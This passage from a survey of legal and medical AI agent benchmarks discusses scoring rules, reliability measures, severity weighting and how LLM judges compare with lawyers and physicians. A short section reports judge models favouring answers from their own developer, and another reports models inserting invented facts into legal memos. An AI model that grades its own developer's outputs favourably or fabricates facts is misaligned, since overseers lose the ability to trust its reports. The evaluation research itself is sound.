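Grupen and colleagues divided the tasks into three equal-sized groups of practice areas and found that a different model led in each. Claude Opus 4.7 led on corporate transactions and investment funds, GPT-5.5 on regulated industries and emerging companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on privacy, tax and work for private clients. They conclude that firms will need several models.

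These differences may not be stable. Pass rates are so low that a few tasks can change the order. In a group of 100 tasks, the difference between 7% and 2% is five memos. Geng and Liu counted single criteria, which gave them far more data, and their results differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher criterion pass rate than GPT-5.5 in 22 of the 24 practice areas, including work for emerging companies and venture capital. Harvey had found GPT-5.5 ahead on that kind of work, but in Geng and Liu's results Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 69.8%.

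That study ran the two models in different harnesses, so it does not show which is better. Its results still suggest that a law firm should not use Harvey's first rankings to choose a model for each department.

### Which behaviours went with success

Harvey also recorded the agents' actions. At each turn, an agent could read a document, search the files, run code, write, check a draft, or edit it. Grupen and colleagues looked for patterns in these actions and compared them with the all-pass rates.

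| Behaviour | Difference in all-pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Revising the work after checking it | +1.5 |
| Checking the draft | +0.8 |
| Researching the files thoroughly before drafting | +0.4 |
| Searching the files for particular facts | +0.3 |
| Using code to calculate or verify | +0.3 |
| Going back to the source documents after drafting | +0.3 |
| Making five or more tool calls in a single turn | −0.5 |
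| Drafting without any later check or revision | −1.2 |

A difference of 1.5 points is large when the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks. It also makes sense that checking a draft helps most when the agent then corrects the errors it finds.

These correlations do not show that revising caused the better results. Claude Opus 4.7 checked and revised its work more visibly than the other models and also had the highest score. It may have scored well for other reasons, and any behaviour typical of Opus would then appear helpful in an average across models. Easy tasks may also leave an agent more room to revise. Harvey, which sells legal AI software, benefits if law firms believe that a good model needs a carefully designed product around it.

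An experiment that changes the agent's procedure but not the model provides better evidence. Geng and Liu did this with Parthenon, their own framework for legal agents, which includes written procedures, tools for checking dates and figures, and a mandatory audit before the agent finishes. With GPT-5.5, the number of fully correct tasks rose from 47 to 137 out of 1,251. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number rose only from 148 to 150, although the criterion pass rate rose from 82.8% to 90.2%.

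This supports the idea that checking helps, but Parthenon changes many things at once, so the gain may have come from something else. Its library contains 1,251 written procedures, as many as the benchmark has tasks. Geng and Liu tried to keep answers and rubric text out of these procedures, but they tested the framework on the same public tasks they developed it for, and it might not produce the same gain on a law firm's own files.

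### How the set-up differs from medicine

PhysicianBench can use code to check whether a referral exists in the patient's record. LAB has no equivalent check because its agents only produce documents. If a memo recommends asking a supplier for consent, the judge can check that the memo contains the recommendation, but the agent does not send the request. Agents in LAB therefore cannot fail by describing an action without carrying it out, which caused many failures among medical agents.

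This is partly a choice by the benchmark's builders. Lawyers also file documents with courts, enter deadlines in calendars and update case systems, and code could check all of these. *OmniaBench* (2026), a general benchmark for agents, has a simulated legal database in which an agent can add evidence to a matter and then inspect the log of changes. A benefits agency's case system is more like that database than like a folder of contracts, because a decision changes a claimant's recorded status or payment.

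Code can also check parts of a legal document. J1-EVAL compares the names in a complaint and the statutes in a criminal judgment with the correct ones, and Legal Research Bench checks links. A person or an LLM judge still has to check whether the cited case supports the lawyer's argument.

Because LAB's files are closed, it also doesn't test legal research. None of the six actions lets the agent search outside the client's files, so it has to rely on the law in those files or on what it remembers. The results without tools in Legal Research Bench suggest that memory is a poor basis for a complete answer. PhysicianBench doesn't let its agents search medical literature either, but that probably matters less, because medical knowledge varies less from state to state than the law does.

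A closed file does have advantages. Everyone tests their agents on the same material, and a new court ruling does not change what an agent can find. The builders can also plant issues in the file and know where each one is.

*Recursa* (2026) describes a newer part of Harvey's LAB called Firm Knowledge, which simulates an entire law firm with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files. Its 250 tasks require the agent to find the right matters first and to judge whether the evidence is complete and current. The tasks still don't test legal research, which Harvey covers separately in BigLaw Bench: Research. According to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*, Harvey chose problems for that benchmark that leading models could not solve even with web search.

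An agent advising on a real acquisition needs to use both skills together, because the facts in the file determine which law to look up. An agent might do well on LAB and on Legal Research Bench and still fail to notice that a clause in one of many contracts raises a question of Delaware law. Similarly, in a benefits case, a payslip or tenancy agreement may determine which rule the adviser has to look up.

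## From single criteria to a headline score

An agent that drafts a memo for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gets about 60 marks, and an agent on PhysicianBench gets between five and nine per task. A leaderboard combines these marks into one score per model, and changing the rule for combining them can change that score more than switching to a better model.

### Average score and all-pass rate

An average score gives partial credit, while an all-pass rate gives none:

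**average score = mean, over all tasks, of (criteria met ÷ criteria in the rubric)**

**all-pass rate = tasks with every criterion met ÷ all tasks**

If a met criterion counts as 1 and an unmet one as 0, the all-pass result for a task is the product of its marks, so one unmet criterion makes the result 0. Some benchmarks, such as HealthBench, weight their criteria. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial research with 701 criteria, reports three results from the same rubrics: the share of criteria met, that share weighted by importance, and the share of questions where the answer meets every criterion.

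*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks and rescored stored runs from three of them.

| Benchmark | Checks per task | All-pass rate | Average score | Tasks with at least half the checks met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | About 60 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | About 3 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
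| τ²-bench (customer support) | 1 or 2 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

Each row uses one set of runs, so differences within a row come only from the scoring rule. On Harvey's tasks, the same agents are credited with completing almost nothing or with doing nearly a third of the work, depending on the rule.

The order of the agents hardly changed. On Harvey's tasks, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.975, the value that results when two of the five agents tie under one rule and the order is otherwise the same. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that five agents are too few for a general conclusion. Still, a law firm may get the same answer from either rule about which agent is best, though it will get different answers about how much work an agent can finish.

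Medical answers show a similar gap. The best model averaged 72.1% on *WHBench* (2026), a test of advice on women's health, but the leading models gave fully correct answers in only about 21% to 36% of cases.

### How 96% of the criteria becomes 27% of the tasks

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks models on 120 of Harvey's private tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first on 19 November 2026, meeting 96.3% of the criteria and completing 27.1% of the tasks.

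If each task has 60 criteria, as in the public set, and meeting one doesn't change an agent's chance of meeting the next, an agent with a criterion pass rate of 0.963 has about a 10% chance (0.963^60) of meeting them all. The table shows the same calculation for other criterion pass rates.

| Criterion pass rate | Chance of meeting all 60 criteria |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 4.6% |
| 96.3% | 10.4% |
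| 98% | 29.8% |
| 99% | 54.7% |

Gemini meets every criterion in 27% of tasks, more than two and a half times the 10.4% in the table, so its failures must be concentrated in a subset of tasks. It passes 96.3% of criteria, which means it misses about 2.2 per task on average. Since all of those misses fall in the other 73% of tasks, it must miss an average of about three in each of them.

One likely reason is that a single misreading can make an agent fail several criteria. In the Crestview takeover task, several criteria depend on each planted issue, so an agent that misunderstands a contract may fail most of them. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and rubrics differ in length. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, the expected all-pass rate would be about 18% instead of 10%, even with independent failures. Vals AI's results by practice area fit this explanation. Averaged over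 all models, the all-pass rate is highest in energy and natural resources (30.5%), but the criterion pass rate is highest in intellectual property and in mergers and acquisitions (94.8% each).

The table also shows why an all-pass rate separates strong models well but weak ones poorly. An improvement from 96.3% to 98% nearly triples the expected score, but models at 80% and 90% both score close to zero. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presented results for 28 models in July, 13 of which had not completed a single task.

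All-pass scoring magnifies chance differences as well as real ones. With 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points, so Vals AI's top five models, which score between 23.3% and 27.1%, are effectively tied. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with pass-or-fail tasks, where neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

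### Two leaderboards for Harvey's private tasks

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also runs a leaderboard on 120 private tasks from Harvey. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Vals AI's board but slightly behind it on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

| | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full, tasks completed | 23.3% | 13.1% |
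| GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks completed | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full, criteria met | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, criteria met | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Invented facts | No separate check | A material one cancels all credit for the task |
| Harness | Harvey's, with some fixes | Its own, without Harvey's document tools (as of July 2026) |
| LLM judges | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
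| Reasoning effort | One result per model in the main ranking | A result for each setting (both models at "Max" here) |

The most obvious difference is the hallucination gate, which gives a task no credit if the work contains an invented fact that Artificial Analysis considers material, meaning that it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor hallucinations do not affect the score. Harvey's rubrics mostly list what a document should contain, so a memo could meet every criterion and still include an invented contract term. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme version of this problem in a benchmark for extracting trade data. Its original scoring software gave 0.987 out of 1 to both the correct records and invented ones, because it checked the form of the submission but not the values.

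Muse Wonder Full had 0.62 material hallucinations per task, about ten times as many as Astra, which had 0.06. Another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen. But it also had 1.68 material hallucinations per task and finished tenth, with a score of 8.9%.

By a rough calculation, the gate could explain the whole reversal. If hallucinations were spread randomly across tasks, an average of 0.62 per task would leave about 54% of Muse Wonder Full's tasks without any, and an average of 0.06 would leave about 94% of Astra's. Dividing the gated scores by these shares gives 24% for Muse Wonder Full and 16% for Astra, close to their scores on Vals AI's board.

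But hallucinations probably don't occur at random, and the other differences between the boards may have had large effects that cancelled out. Reasoning effort alone changes Astra's score a lot. Artificial Analysis gives it 8.1% at medium effort, 13.3% at high, 12.8% at extra high and 15.0% at the maximum. At extra high effort, Astra would be just behind Muse Wonder Full.

The harness can matter as much. Zhang and colleagues tested one model on τ-bench, an earlier customer service benchmark, using the four harnesses that come with it. The model's score varied by up to 0.267, where 1 is perfect, and the ranking of models changed too. Harvey's software accepts a near match for a document's filename, but at launch Artificial Analysis required the exact filename in the instruction, so an agent could fail a whole task because of a slightly different filename.

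The gap between the two models on the second board is 1.9 points, or about two tasks out of 120, which could easily be chance. Only scoring the same runs with and without the gate would isolate its effect. Vals AI warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

Muse Wonder Full still meets more criteria than Astra on both boards. Krsteski and colleagues found that combining the same marks in a different way rarely changes the order of models much. A gate can change the order more because it adds information that the rubric marks don't contain.

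### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task today may fail the same task tomorrow. To measure this, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then estimate what would happen in *k* attempts:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

**pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second estimates the chance that all of them do. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. When *k* = 1, both formulas reduce to *c* ÷ *n*, the ordinary success rate.

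*AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. Its pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the ten runs include at least one success. Its pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 groups of eight contains only successes. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row would have a good experience, which is too literal. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. Ten runs are too few to estimate success over eight attempts with any precision.

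Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the others, as a programmer can by running the code. In a clinic, each attempt may concern a different patient, and nobody may know which plans are wrong, so pass^k is closer to the measure a hospital needs.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, the best model on PhysicianBench in May 2026, completed 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt but only 28% three times out of three. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 10%. GPT-5.5 must therefore succeed reliably on some tasks and almost always fail on others.

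*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never, and the size of each group can be estimated from the published PhysicianBench figures. Liu and colleagues report a pass@3 of 57.4% for GPT-5.5. With 100 tasks and three runs each, the formula above can only give a whole percentage, but 57.4% fits a slightly different formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)³. If they used that one, GPT-5.5 solved 28 tasks every time, 34 once or twice, and 38 never. It would then have failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it solved at least once, so a single successful trial is weak evidence that a hospital can rely on the agent for that kind of case.

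Models can also rank differently when they are scored on reliability. Qwen3.6-Plus completed 13.7% of tasks in a single attempt, more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 6.0%. But Qwen completed only 2% of tasks in all three attempts, and Gemini 3%. That difference is a single task, too small to favor Gemini, but Qwen no longer has an advantage. Consistency matters outside medicine too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust. A benefits office that gave different decisions to two claimants with the same facts would also have a legal problem.

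Where answers earn partial credit, the equivalent measure is worst-at-k:

**worst-at-k = mean, over all tasks, of the lowest score among k answers**

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) calculates worst-case performance from ten answers to each of 60 cases and plots the result as *k*, the number of answers considered, rises from 1 to 10. HealthBench has a similar curve. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower than average performance, so a model with an average score of 60 would have a worst-case score of 40.

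Some decline is inevitable because the lowest of several scores cannot be above their average. An LLM judge that occasionally marks a good answer too harshly also lowers the result. The size of the drop therefore means little on its own, but comparing models at the same *k* can be informative. In the trade data benchmark that Zhang and colleagues repaired, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score, but its worst score was 0, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

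### Weighting errors by severity

None of these measures distinguishes a fatal mistake from a trivial one unless the rubric does. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) builds a medical benchmark around that distinction. Like PhysicianBench, it uses questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. It has 100 cases, plus 1,000 variants that change a detail without changing the right advice.

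For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. The rating determines both the type of error and its weight.

| Rating | An answer makes an error if it... | Possible harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | leaves the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | leaves the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | leaves the action out | Mild | 1 |
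| 4 to 6 | (no error either way) | Uncertain | ⅓ |
| 3 | recommends the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | recommends the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | recommends the action | Severe | 24 |

An action counts as severe only if all three physicians agree. Otherwise it drops to the next level.

The main score combines two weighted shares. Recall is the share of a case's appropriate actions that the answer recommends, and precision is the share of the answer's recommendations that are appropriate. The final score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

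**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose a case has one appropriate action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, for a total of 44. An answer that includes all seven actions except the most important one has a recall of only 20/44, or 45%. If it also recommends one moderately harmful action, with a weight of 8, its precision is 20/28, or 71%, and its F1 is 56%. If it had left out an action with a weight of 1 instead of the most important one, its recall would have been 98%.

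Wu and colleagues tried a range of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes left the ranking of models nearly the same. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but the weights are not a medical judgement that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The score therefore doesn't measure expected harm, and a model with an F1 ten points higher is not necessarily safer by any particular amount.

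The severe error rate is easier to interpret. In tests from May and June 2026, models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A benchmark that counted only harmful recommendations would have given doing nothing a perfect score, which is a good reason to count omissions too.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues caution that their strict grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might also leave out. General models improved when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, so some omissions came from brevity rather than gaps in knowledge. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates those gaps, though a doctor who followed the written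 plan exactly would still have missed the omitted steps.

*IatroBench* (2026) also scores the two kinds of harm separately. Claude Opus and Mistral Large had similar averages for harm by omission (0.79 and 0.86), but Mistral's average for harmful advice was almost four times Opus's (0.61 against 0.16), a difference that a combined score would hide. A Claude Opus model did the scoring, which may have favoured Opus. If the difference is real, a clinic that already checks patients' care against a list might prefer Opus, since a checklist catches missing steps better than it catches bad advice.

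### Should one missed criterion fail the whole task?

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass scoring by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful". Drozdov and colleagues chose the same rule for Legal Research Bench and cite Harvey's independent choice as support. The agreement between the two teams shows that the intuition is natural, but not that all-pass scoring is right for every rubric.

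The example is convincing because all ten risks are important, but Harvey's rubrics also cover details such as formatting. Under an all-pass rule, a criterion that would be "nice to have" under PRBench's labels counts as much as finding that a licence stops being exclusive.

All-pass scoring also increases the effect of mistakes in the rubric. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set. Each one makes a task impossible to pass, so together they could have blocked as many as 17 of the 120 tasks. With partial credit they would hardly have mattered, because there are several thousand criteria.

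A flawed draft can also have value. Geng and Liu accept Harvey's argument, but they call their own system "already useful" even though it fails most tasks. They say it works about 70 times as fast as a lawyer at a tiny fraction of the cost, so the lawyer reviews a draft instead of writing one. These figures exclude the time the lawyer needs to find and fix the gaps, which is probably far longer for two missing risks than for a missing table.

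The right scoring rule depends on whether someone will check the work before it is used. If nobody will, one serious omission can make the work worthless, so an all-pass rate over the serious criteria is appropriate. If a professional will review it, the number and kind of gaps matter more. Artificial Analysis reports some of this information in its "near-pass rate", which is how often a model missed no more than one or two criteria, with no credit for work that contains a material hallucination. Dong and colleagues would replace pass-or-fail results with graded credit. Their method suits tasks whose results can be measured on a natural scale, such as the speed of a program, but there is no such scale for a legal memo.

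*CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, offers a compromise that would suit documents better. It marks some criteria as critical, and failing any of these reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the average across the non-critical criteria. If lawyers marked 20 of the 57 Crestview criteria as critical, a memo that met all 20 and 33 of the other 37 would score 89%, but missing one critical criterion would reduce its score to zero.

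Experts have to decide which criteria are critical, and they will sometimes disagree. But choosing an all-pass rule is also a judgment, because it treats every criterion as critical, and few lawyers or doctors would defend that for each one. In a letter that tells a claimant how much money to expect, the amount and the appeal deadline would clearly be critical, while the order of the paragraphs would not.

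## Who grades the answers: experts, model judges and their disagreements

Averages and all-pass rates both depend on the individual marks being right. In most benchmarks of written work, a language model gives those marks, so the benchmark's builders have to show that its marks are close to those a doctor or lawyer would give. This is difficult because experts in the same field often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

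### How a judge marks a criterion

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the question, the answer and a criterion. It returns "met" or "not met", often with a reason, and code adds up the points. Some judges mark whole answers instead. In *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, each judge reads the case, a reference solution and a model's essay. The judge may credit a solution that differs from the reference only if it is legally sound.

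To test a judge, builders have experts mark the same answers and count how often the verdicts match. As with accuracy on LegalBench, a simple count can flatter a judge that always gives the more common verdict. Medical benchmarks therefore often use macro F1, which *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) defines like this:

**macro F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") ÷ 2**

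F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that match the experts', and recall is the share of the experts' "met" verdicts that match the judge's. The physicians who marked HealthBench replies chose "met" 77% of the time. A judge that always returned "met" would match 77% of their verdicts, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average to a macro F1 of only 0.44.

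Another common measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

### HealthBench's judge and the physicians

OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians to check HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 between the judge and the physicians. The physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

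That is a sensible standard but not a high one. The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, while the full benchmark has more than 48,000. The judge may do better or worse on criteria that a doctor wrote for a single conversation.

Later studies have mixed results. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, tested newer judges on 52 of the original cases. Their macro F1 against the physicians was about 0.67, compared with 0.728 for the physicians against one another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, suggests that a strong general model is not always the best judge. GPT-5.1 scored 0.759 as a strict judge, slightly less than the much smaller Qwen3-8B (0.777), while the builders' own judge model scored 0.826.

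In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both marked, with a κ of 0.512. When the team turned these marks into HealthBench scores, the two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100. A score for one answer is therefore very rough. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

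### Why physicians disagree

Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as some marking more harshly than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When they removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

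Medical uncertainty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement either. Physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the question involved real medical uncertainty but no missing information, and in 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate rose to 28.0% where the question was ambiguous or lacked information.

Benchmark builders could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts. But HealthBench deliberately omits facts from the conversations that test whether a model asks for them, and disagreement was highest there, at 30.0%. For those conversations, builders would do better to state in the criterion which question a good reply has to ask. The improvement might be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

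Most of the disagreement among physicians remains unexplained. 94% of the cases had marks from only two physicians each, so there is no majority when the two disagree. No physician marked the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell differences of opinion from carelessness.

### Checking judges of legal work

In the trial used to choose a judge for Legal Research Bench, three attorneys and three models marked the same 341 criteria, which covered 45 answers. Drozdov and colleagues report that pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria (κ = 0.644). The models agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.5% to 87.4% (κ between 0.708 and 0.726).

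Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the models match or exceed human agreement, but the comparison favours the models. It measures them against the majority verdict of three attorneys, which is a steadier reference than the single colleague's opinion used to measure each attorney. If pairs of attorneys agree 83.4% of the time, the average attorney would agree with the majority on about 92% of criteria, though that majority includes the attorney's own vote.

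They selected GPT-5.4 because its errors were the most balanced. In 5.6% of all comparisons it passed a criterion that the attorneys failed, and in 7.0% it failed one that they passed. The attorneys passed about two thirds of the criteria, so GPT-5.4 was wrong on roughly one in six of the criteria they failed and one in ten of those they passed.

Despite these errors, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority in 39 of 45 cases on whether an answer passed every criterion. One likely reason is that many answers missed several criteria, so they would still fail if the judge wrongly marked one as met.

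Two Chinese legal benchmarks also checked their model judges against experts. *PLawBench* (2026) had three legal experts grade answers to at least a tenth of its questions in each area, then chose as its judge the model whose scores correlated best with the experts' scores. *LexRubric* compared its judge with three experts and then tried three other judges, which ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order.

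Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because models may share the same preferences. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 model judges with three human examiners on Thai bar exam essays. All the humans and models broadly agreed on 12 of the 15 marks studied. On the other three, one examiner disagreed with the other two, and 22 of the 26 models agreed with the two. The exam regulations don't settle which examiners were right, so a large panel of models would have made one defensible reading look like a consensus.

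Judges can also disagree about what a model does badly. *ASSERT* (2026), a study of general AI audits, had three judges examine three AI systems. Every system did worst on false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but worst on giving in to pressure over several turns when Grok 4.3 was the judge. A hospital or law firm that uses criterion scores to find a model's weak spots should therefore check those scores with a second judge.

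### Harvey's two judges and the 5.6% figure

On Vals AI's leaderboard for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each grade every task, and the final score is the average of their two all-pass rates. A task that only one judge passes counts as half a task. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.08% equals 32.5 of the 120 tasks, so the judges disagreed on at least one.

A figure of about 5.6% has circulated since the benchmark's launch as the share of criteria on which two judges disagree. Its origin is unclear, and Vals AI publishes no disagreement rate for the two judges, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. Drozdov and colleagues also report 5.6%, but theirs is the share of criteria on a different benchmark that GPT-5.4 passed and the attorneys failed.

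According to Geng and Liu, the median Harvey task has 57 criteria, so at such a rate the two judges would disagree on about three of them. If the disagreements were spread at random, the judges would agree on every criterion in only 4% of such tasks.

How much the judges' disagreement affects the all-pass rate depends on how good the agent is. A memo that clearly misses ten criteria fails with both judges, regardless of any disputed marks. Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of the criteria on average, so each judge marks about 3.7% as failed. If the judges disagreed on 5.6% of its criteria, both would mark only about 0.9% as failed. Most of its lost marks would then be disputed, and the choice of judge would largely determine which of its memos passed.

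### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It matters because the companies that make the leading models often make the judges too. OpenAI, for example, uses GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, on which its own models lead.

Builders usually respond by using several judges, as Harvey did for its first results. Artificial Analysis averages three judges, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and reports "minimal self-preference", but gives no figures with that statement. Averaging reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge added three points to the scores of its own developer's models, models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would still have a one-point advantage over those from Google and Meta. *GPBam* takes the median of three judges from different developers, which limits the influence of any one unusual score.

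Self-preference has not determined the ranking on Vals AI's leaderboard. Its judges come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but models from other companies hold the first eleven places. A smaller bias could still change the order of models with close scores. When a judge and a model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second judge, a simple safeguard that other benchmarks could copy.

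### Choosing between two answers

Experts can also pick the better of two answers without a rubric. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing on its own. GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from many professions, uses such comparisons.

Researchers often turn the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer or group of answers a strength, θ:

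**chance that A beats B = e^θA ÷ (e^θA + e^θB)**

Two sides of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a side that is stronger by 1 has a chance of about 73%. The fitted strengths are the ones that best match all the choices.

For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues tested both methods with the same lawyers. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. They then prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

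The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each of the three levels and either scored them all with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. Yang and colleagues then checked which method put the answers in the intended order.

| | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
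| Share of individual comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The gap is much wider in the first row because pooling cancels out individual mistakes. Lawyers picked the intended winner only about two times in three, but that is enough for a group to get the order right on most tasks. Pooling did little for the rubrics because even their average scores often did not follow the intended order. The second row, where chance would give 50%, is more relevant for a firm with a single reviewer.

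The rubrics did badly mainly because both answers got the same number of points in about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion. Harvey wrote these rubrics in 2024, with between 2 and 26 criteria per task. The study therefore shows that one set of older rubrics ranked a newer model's answers poorly, but rubrics with 57 criteria might do better.

The model judges showed the same pattern. All eight did better with comparisons than with rubrics, including the five below.

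| Grader | Pairwise preferences that match the intended order | Rubric comparisons that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores often ranked answers in the wrong order because of its deductions. It gave better answers more positive points but also deducted more from them. Without the deductions, it scored "excellent" answers above "intermediate" ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference to their results.

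### How much of the preference is for length

The better answers in JudgmentBench were almost always longer, so a grader that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% therefore does not prove that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by having Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, but only 43.7% afterwards.

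A simple calculation separates length from everything else. It assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

**effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3 points**

**everything else = (70.3 + 43.7) ÷ 2 − 50 = 7.0 points**

By this estimate, about two thirds of the advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would have picked the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The figures come from different samples, longer legal work may be better if it covers more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers. Still, the result makes the advantage of preferences over rubrics look much smaller.

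The intended order also may not have been the true order of quality. A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic, but one model produced them all by following one kind of prompt, which raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real memo can be thorough but imprecise. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched the intended order in only 55.7% of their comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may care less about length or look for qualities that the prompt didn't vary.

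Whether comparing answers in pairs saves time depends on the number of answers. Three answers require three comparisons or three rubric scores. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which would take about 86 minutes to compare at the lawyers' median speed, while ten rubric scores would take 47 minutes. Builders can reduce the time by comparing only some of the pairs, and they don't have to spend time writing a rubric.

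A more basic limit is that a preference shows which answer is better but not whether either is good enough. Salinas et al. (2026) had 16 US law professors make 2,918 blind comparisons of answers to questions about contract law. The models' answers won 75.33% of the time against other professors' answers. The judges also considered 3.53% of the models' answers harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. A benefits agency would also need a separate check like this, because the better of two letters may still state the wrong amount.

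### Rubrics written by models

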